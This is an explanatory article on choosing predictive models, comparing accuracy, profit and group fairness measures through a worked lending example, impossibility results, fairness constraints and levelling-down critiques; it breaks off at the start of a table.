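# Accuracy, profit and group fairness in choosing a predictive model, and whether fairness should be a separate objective

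## How a model is chosen, and what accuracy, profit and equal outcomes measure

A predictive model uses data about a person to estimate something unknown about them, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will be arrested again, or a patient has a disease. Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers use these estimates to decide whom to approve, release, treat or hire. An organisation usually has several candidate models. Model selection means choosing among them and choosing the cutoffs that turn estimates into decisions.

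Organisations usually choose the model that predicts most accurately or earns the most profit. That choice often leaves social groups with unequal outcomes, because the model approves one group more often than another or makes more mistakes about one of them. People who see this as a problem disagree about how fairness should enter the choice. Some set a limit on the inequality in advance and maximise accuracy or profit within it. Others let a preference for fairness change the decisions but not the predictions. Still others would measure and report fairness as a separate objective alongside accuracy or profit, and choose the balance openly. Some critics reject accuracy and profit altogether as ways to judge a model.

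Fairness has no agreed definition. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) quotes the international standards for AI, which define fair treatment as treatment that "respects established facts, beliefs and norms" and is not based on favouritism or unjust discrimination. A lender cannot compute whether a decision meets this definition, so most research on model selection uses group fairness, which compares a rate, such as the approval rate, between groups. The difference between two groups' rates is called the gap.

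### Scores, cutoffs and the single number

A learning algorithm takes past cases with recorded outcomes and fits a prediction function to them. The function turns a new person's data, such as income, debts and payment history, into a score, which in lending is an estimated probability of repayment. A decision rule then turns the score into a decision, usually by approving people above a cutoff and declining those below it. A lender can change who gets a loan without changing any scores by moving the cutoff for everyone or for only one group.

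Developers usually compare candidate models on a single number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly when checked against recorded outcomes. A model can be highly accurate without being useful. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives the example of a model that always predicts that a person will have no fatal traffic accident next year. The model is almost always right, but it can't tell risky drivers from safe ones. Another common number is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't involve a cutoff, so two lenders whose models have the same AUC can approve very different numbers of people.

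The most accurate cutoff is a repayment probability of one half, which means approving anyone more likely than not to repay. That makes sense only when both kinds of mistake cost the same, and for a lender they do not. A bank loses the amount it lent if a borrower defaults, but only the interest if it turns away someone who would have repaid. Profit, the decision-maker's expected gain, takes this difference into account.

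Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive the best cutoff from the value of each possible result. In lending terms there are four:

- a benefit $b_{00}$ from approving someone who repays
- a cost $c_{01}$ from approving someone who defaults
- a benefit $b_{11}$ from declining someone who would have defaulted
- a cost $c_{10}$ from declining someone who would have repaid

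Comparing the expected value of approving with that of declining, they find that declining is the better action once the probability of default reaches

$$t = \frac{b_{00} + c_{10}}{b_{00} + b_{11} + c_{01} + c_{10}}$$

With four equal values this gives one half, the accuracy cutoff. For a lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default, and neither gains nor loses by declining, $t = 1/5$. The lender should decline anyone with a default risk above 20%, which means requiring a repayment probability of at least 0.8.

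### A lending example

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses that four-to-one ratio in one of its simulations of a bank. The expected profit on a loan to someone with repayment probability $p$ is $p - 4(1-p)$, or $5p - 4$, so the lender breaks even at $p = 0.8$. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the lender's scores are exactly right.

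| Repayment probability | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.50 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | −1.50 | 20 | 30 |

The lender maximises profit by approving only the applicants at 0.9. It approves 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, and earns 90 × 0.5 = 45. The gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points. The lender applies one cutoff without regard to group, and the scores contain no errors. The gap exists entirely because fewer of B's applicants are above the break-even point.

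It also depends on the terms of the loan. Liu and colleagues run a second simulation in which a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns. That would raise the break-even probability to about 0.91, and the lender in the example would then approve nobody. The gap would be zero, so a small gap is not necessarily a good result.

### The price of closing the gap

Starting from the profit-maximising rule, the lender can close the gap by one point either by approving one more person in group B at 0.75, which lowers profit by 0.25, or by turning away one person in group A at 0.9, which lowers profit by 0.5. Approving is cheaper. Thirty more approvals in group B bring both groups to 60, and profit falls by 7.5 to 37.5. The exchange rate, meaning the profit given up for each percentage point of gap closed, is 7.5 / 30 = 0.25.

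The lender approves only 30 of the 40 Group B applicants who score 0.75, so it needs a lottery or some other tie-breaker to choose among them. The groups also now face different cutoffs, which may bring a legal challenge.

A lender that wants to avoid group-specific cutoffs could lower the cutoff to 0.75 for everyone. It would then approve 80 people in group A and 70 in group B. The gap shrinks to 10 points, but the lender makes 60 loss-making loans instead of 30, and profit drops to 30.

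| Decision rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap (points) | Profit | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 60.5% |
| 20 more approvals in B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 65.5% |
| 30 more approvals in B | 60 | 60 | 0 | 37.5 | 68% |
| One cutoff at 0.75 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 30 | 75.5% |
| Approve everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 | −45 | 75.5% |

Look at the second and fourth rows. Both leave a gap of 10 points, and one earns 40 where the other earns 30. Nobody who cares only about profit and the gap has a reason to pick the common cutoff at 0.75. It is a dominated model: another available option matches or beats it on every objective and beats it on at least one. (The third row dominates it too, with a smaller gap and more profit.)

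The options that no other option dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Here the frontier is a straight line from a profit of 45 at a gap of 30 to a profit of 37.5 at a gap of zero, and the second row lies on it. Moving along the line trades profit for a smaller gap, or the reverse, so choosing among its points is a matter of values. Choosing a point off the line is wasteful, because another option would improve profit or the gap without worsening the other. When there are thousands of candidate models, too many to list by hand, developers use algorithms to trace the frontier.

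The line is straight only because everyone the lender adds has the same score. With a continuous range of scores, the lender would start with people just below break-even, who cost it almost nothing, and then move on to riskier applicants. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that profit is a concave function of the share of a group approved. Closing the first points of the gap therefore costs the lender little profit and closing the last ones costs much more, which a single average exchange rate between profit and the gap can hide.

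In the table, accuracy rises as profit falls. Under the profit-maximising rule, the lender expects to be right about 81 of the 90 people it approves. It also expects to be right about 40 of the people it declines, because 15 of those at 0.75 and 25 of those at 0.5 would have defaulted. That is 121 correct decisions out of 200, or 60.5%. Each extra loan at 0.75 replaces a decision that had a 25% chance of being right with one that has a 75% chance. Making thirty of these loans adds 15 correct decisions, which raises accuracy to 68% but lowers profit.

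Closing the gap therefore lowers this lender's profit but raises the model's accuracy. Accuracy counts refusing a good borrower and approving a defaulter as one mistake each, but approving a defaulter costs the lender four times as much. Anyone who claims that fairness reduces performance needs to say which measure of performance they mean.

In another worked example, accuracy moves in the opposite direction. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank with 20 applicants and a single cutoff of 0.55. The bank approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, and classifies 70% of applicants correctly. Lowering the cutoff to 0.30 reduces accuracy to 65% if done for the protected group alone, and to 55% if done for everyone. Accuracy falls because the bank's cutoff starts close to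 one half, so most of the people it adds are likely to default, whereas the lender above starts at 0.8 and most of the people it adds will repay.

In the lending example, approving everyone has a gap of zero and the highest accuracy available, since approving or rejecting people at 0.5 is equally accurate on average. Mourali and colleagues therefore overstate the conflict when they conclude that optimising for accuracy or for equal impact "inevitably" harms the other. The frontier also depends on which objectives are included. If the only objectives were accuracy and the gap, approving everyone would dominate every other row of the table, even though it loses 45.

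### Different measures of equal outcomes

The gap so far is in approval rates. A rule that closes it satisfies demographic parity, which means that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to this measure on two grounds. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. The measure also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups have different base rates (the share of a group that has the outcome). In the example, the base rates of repayment are 79% in group A and 72% in group B, so a lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those who repay and still have a gap of 7 points.

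Equal approval also differs from equal benefit. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, a borrower's credit score rises 75 points after repaying and falls 150 after defaulting, so a loan helps the borrower on average only if the repayment probability is above two thirds. When they applied this to US credit scores from 2003, with the four-to-one loss ratio, demographic parity led the simulated bank to lend to so many Black applicants that the group's average score fell. The 30 extra loans in the lending example are safer for borrowers by this measure, since a borrower with a repayment probability of 0.75 gains about 19 points on average.

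Hardt and colleagues instead propose equal opportunity, which means that people who qualify, here those who would repay, are approved at the same rate in each group. They also define a stricter version, equalized odds, which adds equal approval rates among people who would default. This is the same as equal error rates, because the lender's two kinds of error are rejecting people who would repay and approving people who would default.

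A score is calibrated by group if, among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the outcome, and that share equals the score. The scores in the lending example are calibrated by construction. Real models often come close without being designed to. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census data for three large states, and its scores were nearly calibrated for the three largest racial groups. They expect this when a model's inputs include group membership or other data that reveal it. A related measure, predictive parity, applies to decisions and is met if, among the people approved, the same share of each group repays.

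The table shows these rates for group A, whose treatment does not change, and for group B before and after the 30 extra approvals.

| Rate | Group A | Group B, one cutoff at 0.8 | Group B, 30 more approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of all applicants | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 68.4% | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Approved, of those who would default | 28.6% | 10.7% | 37.5% |
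| Repaid, of those approved | 90% | 90% | 82.5% |

With a single cutoff, predictive parity holds and the other three rates differ between the groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that this is normal because error rates depend on how risk is distributed around the cutoff within each group. Groups with different distributions of risk will have different error rates even if every score is right. In group B, 45 of the 72 people who would repay fall below the cutoff, compared with 25 of 79 in group A.

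After the extra approvals, demographic parity holds, and equal opportunity very nearly holds too, though that is a coincidence of these numbers. But applicants who would default now get loans more often in group B than in group A, and approved borrowers in group B now repay less often than those in group A.

### Why the measures conflict

No cleverer choice of cutoffs would have avoided this. The best-known illustration is the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the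 records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found both patterns in them. She then showed that the second pattern produces the first, by way of an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the group's base rate. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders not rated high risk. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the first fraction is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, FPR must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Equalising FPR would require PPV or FNR to differ between the groups.

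Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone applies a cutoff. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and likewise for people who do not. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

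The argument is short enough to run on the lending example. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who will repay, which is 79 for group A and 72 for group B. Let $y$ be the average score of people who will repay and $x$ the average score of people who will default. Then

$$21x + 79y = 79 \quad \text{and} \quad 28x + 72y = 72$$

The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups, so both equations must hold at once. The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and there would be other solutions. The lender's scores are imperfect and fail both conditions. Future repayers average 0.82 in group A and 0.75 in group B, and future defaulters average 0.67 in group A and 0.63 in group B.

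Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

When base rates differ, a lender can satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates only if its decisions are no better than chance at telling repayers from defaulters. Perfect foresight does not remove this conflict, because it still leaves the 7-point gap in approval rates. A lender with calibrated scores can still equalise approval rates, but it will generally need different cutoffs for different groups.

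Nobody disputes the algebra, but its implications for choosing a model are less settled. Kleinberg and colleagues infer that almost any set of risk scores, whether produced by a machine or a person, can reasonably be criticized as biased, and they decline to recommend one measure over another. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider equal error rates and demographic parity poor definitions of fairness, so they think a proof that these definitions conflict shows little about the limits of fair decision-making. At a minimum, anyone who says that a model is fair, or fairer than another, should say which measure they used.

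The choice of fairness measure also affects profit. Hardt and colleagues calculated the effect for a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 that covered four racial groups. A single cutoff for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit by more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group it predicts worst.

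The exact percentages deserve little weight, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts. At the usual cutoff for prime loans, 18% of people had such a default, while roughly 2% default on a new loan. The spread between the fairness definitions is more informative. With the same scores and the same lender, fairness costs between 7% and 30% of profit, depending on the definition.

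## Fairness as a limit on the most accurate or profitable choice

People who treat fairness as a limit think some disparities between groups are unacceptable however profitable they are, just as a landlord may not leave out a fire escape to earn more rent from the space. On this view, an organisation should first decide how large a gap it will tolerate, then choose the most accurate or profitable model within that limit. Setting the limit in advance also protects it, because an organisation that weighs fairness against profit case by case can always find a time when profit seems more urgent.

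Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, object to most of the fairness limits in common use, but they grant that a person can defend these limits in principle as moral rules that hold regardless of the results in a particular case.

Hardt and colleagues also argue that the lender should bear the burden when a model predicts badly. If a model can't pick out the good borrowers in some group, a profit-maximising lender turns many of them away. When the group is small, the lender has little to gain from improving its predictions for that group. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of good borrowers in every group, so it has to accept more defaults in the group it predicts badly. This shifts the burden from the applicants to the lender, and only the lender can invest in better data.

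### The best rule within the limit

Let $d$ be a decision rule, $U(d)$ its expected profit or accuracy, and $r_A(d)$ and $r_B(d)$ the rates to compare, such as approval rates. The problem is

$$\max_d \; U(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |r_A(d) - r_B(d)| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap allowed. In the lending example, a limit of 30 points or more changes nothing, because the profit-maximising rule already meets it. A tighter limit moves the lender along the Pareto frontier, towards equal approval rates and lower profit.

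If the lender may use group membership, the solution is usually a separate cutoff for each group. Suppose the lender has already decided how many people to approve in A and how many in B, which fixes the gap in approval rates. The lender then makes the most profit by approving the highest scorers in each group, which means using one cutoff per group. This is true for any pair of numbers, including the best pair.

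The cutoffs themselves follow from putting a price on the gap (every limit implies one). Say that closing the gap by one point is worth $\lambda$. Approving someone in group A widens the gap by a point and approving someone in group B narrows it by a point, so the lender should approve when

$$\text{A: } 5p - 4 > \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 5p - 4 > -\lambda$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the exchange rate in the example, the cutoffs are 0.85 for group A and 0.75 for group B. Nobody in group A scores between 0.8 and 0.85, so nobody in A loses a loan. The group B applicants who score 0.75 are exactly at their cutoff, so the lottery decides which of them get loans.

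Limits on error rates are harder to analyse, because the gap between groups then depends on which of the chosen people would have had the outcome. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove that separate cutoffs for each group are still best under one such limit, equal false positive rates. In their setting, pretrial detention, this limit requires courts to detain the same share of each group among defendants who would commit no violent crime if released.

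If a court detains some low-risk members of a group while releasing some higher-risk members of the same group, it can prevent more violent crime without changing the group's false positive rate. Releasing 100 of the low-risk detainees frees more harmless people than detaining 100 of the higher-risk people locks up, so the court can detain slightly more higher-risk people than the number of low-risk people it releases. It then holds more people in total but no more harmless ones, so the number of detainees who would have committed a violent crime rises. Any rule other than a risk cutoff within each group can be improved by such a swap. The argument also works when the limit lets the groups' false positive rates differ by a fixed amount.

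Equalized odds is an exception because it requires two rates to match across groups, and a single cutoff per group generally can't match both. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two cutoffs in a group. The lender approves everyone above the upper cutoff, declines everyone below the lower one, and decides at random for anyone in between.

### From adjusting decisions to constraining the training

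Hardt and colleagues' method adjusts an existing model's decisions without retraining it, using only the model's scores, the recorded outcomes and group membership. They proved that if the original scores are the best possible, the adjusted rule is the best of all rules that meet the fairness criterion. But the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, and treating applicants differently by group may be illegal.

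In *Fairness Constraints* (2015, final version 2017), Zafar, Valera and colleagues tried to avoid that. Their models use group membership during training but not when making decisions. The researchers aimed to meet the "80% rule", a guideline supported by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which one group's rate of favourable decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. The lender in the example is at 50%. It could comply by approving 18 more applicants in group B, which would lower its profit to 40.5.

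A training algorithm can't easily maximise accuracy under the 80% rule, because the rule makes the mathematical problem non-convex, meaning that a search can get stuck on a poor solution. Zafar and colleagues replaced it with a limit on a covariance:

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,d_\theta(x_i)\right| \le c$$

Here $z_i$ records person $i$'s group, $\bar z$ is its average, and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is how far the person falls on the favourable or unfavourable side of the model's dividing line. The left-hand side is large when one group tends to fall further on the favourable side. In their experiments, lowering $c$ brought the groups' rates closer together, though they could not derive which $c$ would guarantee 80%. They also reversed the problem, minimising the covariance while allowing only a fixed loss of performance. That version suits an employer who can justify some disparity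 by business need but must keep it as small as possible.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, published the following year, worked out what the best rule looks like when the limit is approximate and the model does not receive group membership. In that case the cutoff varies from person to person, according to how strongly their other data suggest that they belong to one group or the other. In the lending example, if $q$ is the probability that an applicant belongs to group A, the cutoff becomes

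$$\frac{4 + \lambda(2q - 1)}{5}$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, an applicant who looks 90% likely to belong to group B faces a cutoff of 0.76, whichever group they are in. So the best constrained rule still treats applicants differently by group after group membership is removed from the inputs, but less precisely. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this person-by-person correction to several characteristics at once.

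### What the limits cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also estimated how much such limits would reduce public safety. They used the Broward County records that ProPublica had compiled for its COMPAS investigation, restricted to 3,377 Black and white defendants whom they could follow for two years. They trained their own model, without using race, to predict arrest for a violent crime within those two years. It ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73).

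Each rule in the comparison detained 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The baseline rule used a single cutoff for everyone, which prevents the most violent crime. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

They then found the safest rule under each of three limits: demographic parity (here, equal detention rates), equal false positive rates, and conditional parity, which required equal detention rates only among defendants with a similar number of prior convictions (none, 1–2, 3–4, or 5 or more). They repeated this on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and cutoffs on 70% of the records and measuring the results on the rest.

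| Limit | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the single cutoff would release |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional parity | 4% | 10% |

The cheapest limit is not necessarily a bargain, since conditional parity need not reduce the overall racial gap at all.

These results depend on holding the overall detention rate at 30%. Under demographic parity, both groups must then be detained at that rate, so the rate for white defendants rises from 18% to 30% while the rate for Black defendants falls from 40% to 30%. A county could instead release more Black defendants without detaining anyone else, which would mean less detention and probably more crime. The estimates also use arrests as the record of crime, treat every violent crime as equally serious, and leave out the long-term effects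 of detention. They are still useful because they give a county a specific estimate of the effect on safety to debate, rather than a general worry.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the single cutoff is also equal in one sense, because it holds every defendant to the same standard of risk. A county that adopts one of the fairness limits gives up this equality as well as some safety.

### Closing the gap by making people worse off

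A limit on the gap only limits the difference between two rates, so a lender can meet it by lowering the higher one. Suppose the lender in the example approves nobody new in group B and rejects 30 of the 60 best applicants in group A. Both groups then have a 30% approval rate. The table adds each group's error rate, the share of its members the lender expects to misjudge.

| Decision rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Profit | Error in A | Error in B |
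|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 31% | 48% |
| 30 more approvals in B | 60 | 60 | 37.5 | 31% | 33% |
| 30 fewer approvals in A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 55% | 48% |
| Approve nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79% | 72% |

The last three rows all have a gap of zero. In the third row, 30 people with a 90% chance of repaying lose their loans, nobody in group B gains one, and the lender earns only 30. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it has long been an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. An ugly example is Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

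A profit-maximising lender would not choose the third row here, because approving the 40 people in group B with a repayment probability of 0.75 is cheaper. But if their repayment probability were 0.65, each extra loan would cost 0.75 in expected profit, while turning away someone in group A would still cost 0.5. The most profitable way to close the gap would then be to refuse 30 of group A's best applicants.

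With a smooth spread of scores, some levelling down is almost guaranteed, because the best rule raises one group's cutoff while lowering the other's. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain that changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is least sure about it, and both groups contain such decisions. They ran the standard tutorial code for Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, on census income data, with a more flexible model than the tutorial's. Under each of the three fairness measures they tried, the toolkit narrowed the gap partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. Sample code from IBM's toolkit did the same on German credit data. Developers can easily miss this, because fairness reports usually give the gap between the two groups' rates but not the rates themselves.

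Zafar and colleagues had already found an extreme case when they trained models on 41,188 records from a bank's marketing campaign to predict who would take out a term deposit. They treated customers aged 25 to 60 as the protected group. Their constrained models closed the gap between the groups only by reclassifying younger and older customers as unlikely to take one out. No one in the protected group gained, and the bank would have lost likely customers.

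In medicine, a fairness limit can harm every group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues modelled diabetes screening using US health survey data on 18,000 adults. Earlier research suggests that screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%. A clinic using that cutoff would screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To screen 85% of each group, it would have to lower the cutoff to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then have tests whose burdens outweigh the benefits, and some Asian patients would miss tests they need.

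Requiring equal error rates causes the same problem. Under the 1.5% cutoff, screening misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. Lowering the cutoff to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would bring both figures to 0.7%, but it would screen some white patients whose risk is too low to justify it and leave out some Asian patients whose risk is high enough.

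A fairness limit is harder to justify in the diabetes case than in the lending one. The clinic's cutoff is meant to benefit patients, so moving it away from 1.5% hurts the patients affected, and a limit that requires the move would need a justification other than their interests. A limit on a lender can help applicants because the lender sets its cutoff for its own benefit. The 30 extra loans in group B cost the lender money but help the average borrower.

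### What defenders can reply

One reply is that levelling down counts against equality as a target, but not against other limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, which require each group to reach at least a stated level of approvals or of another outcome that matters. If the lender must approve at least 60% of each group, turning away people in group A can't help it comply, and the cheapest way to comply is to approve 30 more people in group B. On the census data, raising the minimum increased the rate of favourable predictions for women until it matched the rate for men, without lowering the men's rate. These models were usually less accurate than ordinary constrained models with the same gap between groups, because they couldn't narrow the gap by lowering the higher rate, which would have sacrificed less accuracy.

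A minimum can also be too high. A minimum of 80% would require the lender to approve ten people in group B who are as likely to default as to repay. By Liu and colleagues' figures, such loans harm borrowers on average.

Minimax fairness instead limits errors, either by choosing the rule that makes the highest group error as low as possible or by capping every group's error at a set level. This resembles the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that inequalities are tolerable if they benefit the worst off. In the table, turning away good applicants in group A raises the highest group error from 48% to 55%, so minimax fairness rules it out. With a cap of 33%, the lender approves 30 more applicants in group B.

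How much minimax requires depends on how errors are measured. If the clinic measures them by their expected cost to patients, the 1.5% cutoff is already best for each group separately, so minimax does not require changing it, which answers the diabetes objection. But the same is true of the lender's single cutoff at 0.8 if the lender measures errors by their cost to itself, so minimax would not require any more loans in group B. Minimax changes decisions only when the measure of error includes something the decision-maker would otherwise ignore, or when one shared model has to trade accuracy in one group against accuracy in another.

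Zafar and colleagues added a condition to keep the model from taking a favourable prediction away from any individual in the better-off group who had one under the unconstrained model. The model then closed the gap between the groups by making more favourable predictions in both, with a larger loss of accuracy.

The charge of levelling down often fails when resources are fixed, because what one group loses goes to another. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with a $10,000 budget for free rides to court, where rides for Black residents cost more because they live further from the courthouse. Spending the money to maximise attendance gets 730 additional people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides gets 710 additional people to court. Someone who cares about who receives public help might reasonably accept 20 fewer appearances.

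Some defenders would accept levelling down as a temporary measure. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that developers could deliberately hold back performance for the group a model serves best, to give the buyer a commercial reason to improve it for everyone else. This is a harsher form of Hardt and colleagues' incentive argument and shares its weakness, because it works only if better data exist and cost the buyer less than the penalty does. In cancer screening, holding back performance would cause missed diagnoses before the developers knew whether the incentive worked.

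Chohlas-Wood and colleagues see most fairness limits as useful rules of thumb that should be dropped when they hurt the people they are meant to protect. Others would go further and judge a model directly by the welfare of everyone it affects. Someone who thinks a limit is right in itself can refuse to drop it, but should then say openly who is made worse off and how.

Defenders of a fairness limit also have to choose the number themselves, because the optimisation doesn't set it. A limit of 10 points rules out a gap of 11 no matter how much profit it would add, but puts no penalty on a gap of 9. A lender that must keep its gap within 10 points has no reason to close the rest, even though in the example that would cost only another 2.5 in profit.

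## Fairness as a preference that changes decisions but not predictions

Economists usually treat fairness as a preference rather than a fixed limit, so a decision-maker will give up other things for it, but only up to a point. In an example from *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021), a lender wants to lend to people who will repay and also wants similar lending rates across neighbourhoods. The lender states how much it cares about each, then looks for the decision rule that does best overall.

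In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) conclude from this approach that "a preference for fairness should not change the choice of estimator." An estimator is the method that produces the prediction function. If they are right, a lender that cares about fairness and one that does not should use the same scores and differ only in their cutoffs. Their conclusion is known as the equity irrelevance result.

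### From a preference to a pair of cutoffs

Suppose a planner, the economists' term for someone who decides on society's behalf, values both how well the approved people do and what share of them belong to group B.

Once she has decided how many people to approve in each group, her best choice is to approve those with the best prospects, as the constrained lender did. Her preference for fairness determines those two numbers, and therefore the cutoffs, but it does not affect how she ranks people within a group.

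Suppose a mistake in the ranking puts someone with worse prospects in the place of someone with better prospects from the same group. This lowers the outcomes without improving representation. The planner therefore wants the most accurate ranking she can get, regardless of how much she cares about fairness.

In the lending example, suppose the lender values each extra loan in group B at 0.3, beyond its profit or loss, until B's approval rate matches A's. The scores stay at 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5, and group A's cutoff stays at 0.8. Group B's cutoff falls to 0.74, because a loan at that probability loses 0.3. The lender makes the 30 extra loans at 0.75, losing 0.25 on each. If it valued them at only 0.2, B's cutoff would be 0.76 and nobody new would get a loan.

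Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove another version, in which the planner doesn't care about representation as such but gives more weight to good outcomes in the disadvantaged group. She multiplies each person's expected outcome by their group's weight and approves from the top until the places run out. Suppose the lender has money for 90 loans, wants as many repaid as possible, and gives group B a weight of 1.25. An applicant in B at 0.75 then counts for 0.94 and goes ahead of an applicant in A at 0.9. (With these numbers the lender would fund 70 people in B and only 20 in A, so the weights need some care.)

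The best rule is again one cutoff per group, applied to unaltered predictions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same kind of rule under particular fairness limits, and here it holds for any weights. This planner also has no reason to level down, so she refuses someone in group A only when the place goes to somebody else.

### The college admissions study

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues tried the idea on college admissions, in a study they describe more fully in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). The data come from a US survey that followed a nationally representative sample of students from eighth grade in 1988 into their mid-twenties. The researchers studied the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They used school grades, test scores and similar records to predict whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75,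 about a B minus. It did for 17.8% of the white students and 30.5% of the Black students.

The researchers compared three models: one that left out race, one that first adjusted the inputs so that Black and white students had the same average grades and scores, and one that used race as an input. In each simulation, the college admitted half of all students. They varied the Black share of the class by ranking the two groups separately and going further down one list or the other.

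When the share of admitted students with low college grades was held at 14%, the class was 7% Black with the race-blind model, 11% with the adjusted inputs and 19% with the model that used race. Including race improved both equity and efficiency, because the college could admit more Black students with the same academic results or get better results with the same number of Black students.

This is because school records predict college grades differently for the two groups. A model without race has to fit one relationship to everyone, and with nine white students for every Black one, it mostly fits the white students. It placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the model with race placed in the safest tenth. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues also give a made-up example in which managers rate salesmen honestly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model without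 gender treats a low rating as a bad sign for anyone and so underrates the women, while a model with gender can learn to disregard their ratings.

The 19% figure is in the direction the theory predicts, but I would put little weight on its size. Black students are about 10% of the sample and the college admits half of it, so on the raw counts a class that is 19% Black includes about 450 of the 469 Black students. When nearly all of them are admitted, it hardly matters how a model ranks them.

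US colleges could hardly use such a model now, because the Supreme Court effectively abolished affirmative action in admissions in June 2023 (*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, 2024).

### Choosing the prediction function

The advice is to choose the prediction function for accuracy alone and account for fairness when setting the cutoffs. Removing group membership from the inputs, or constraining training, may discard information that a planner who values fairness could use.

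*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) provides good evidence for this. On every dataset in its experiments, taking the most accurate model and giving each group its own cutoffs matched or beat the other fairness methods at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

However, accuracy here can't mean the share of correct decisions or the profit at one cutoff. Suppose the lender can choose among three sets of scores for group B, all calibrated, with group A's scores as before. The first set has the usual scores of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. The second doesn't distinguish the applicants at 0.75 from those at 0.5, and gives them all 0.64. The third doesn't distinguish those at 0.9 from those at 0.75, and gives them all 0.81.

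| Scores for group B | Highest possible profit | Profit with 60 approvals in each group |
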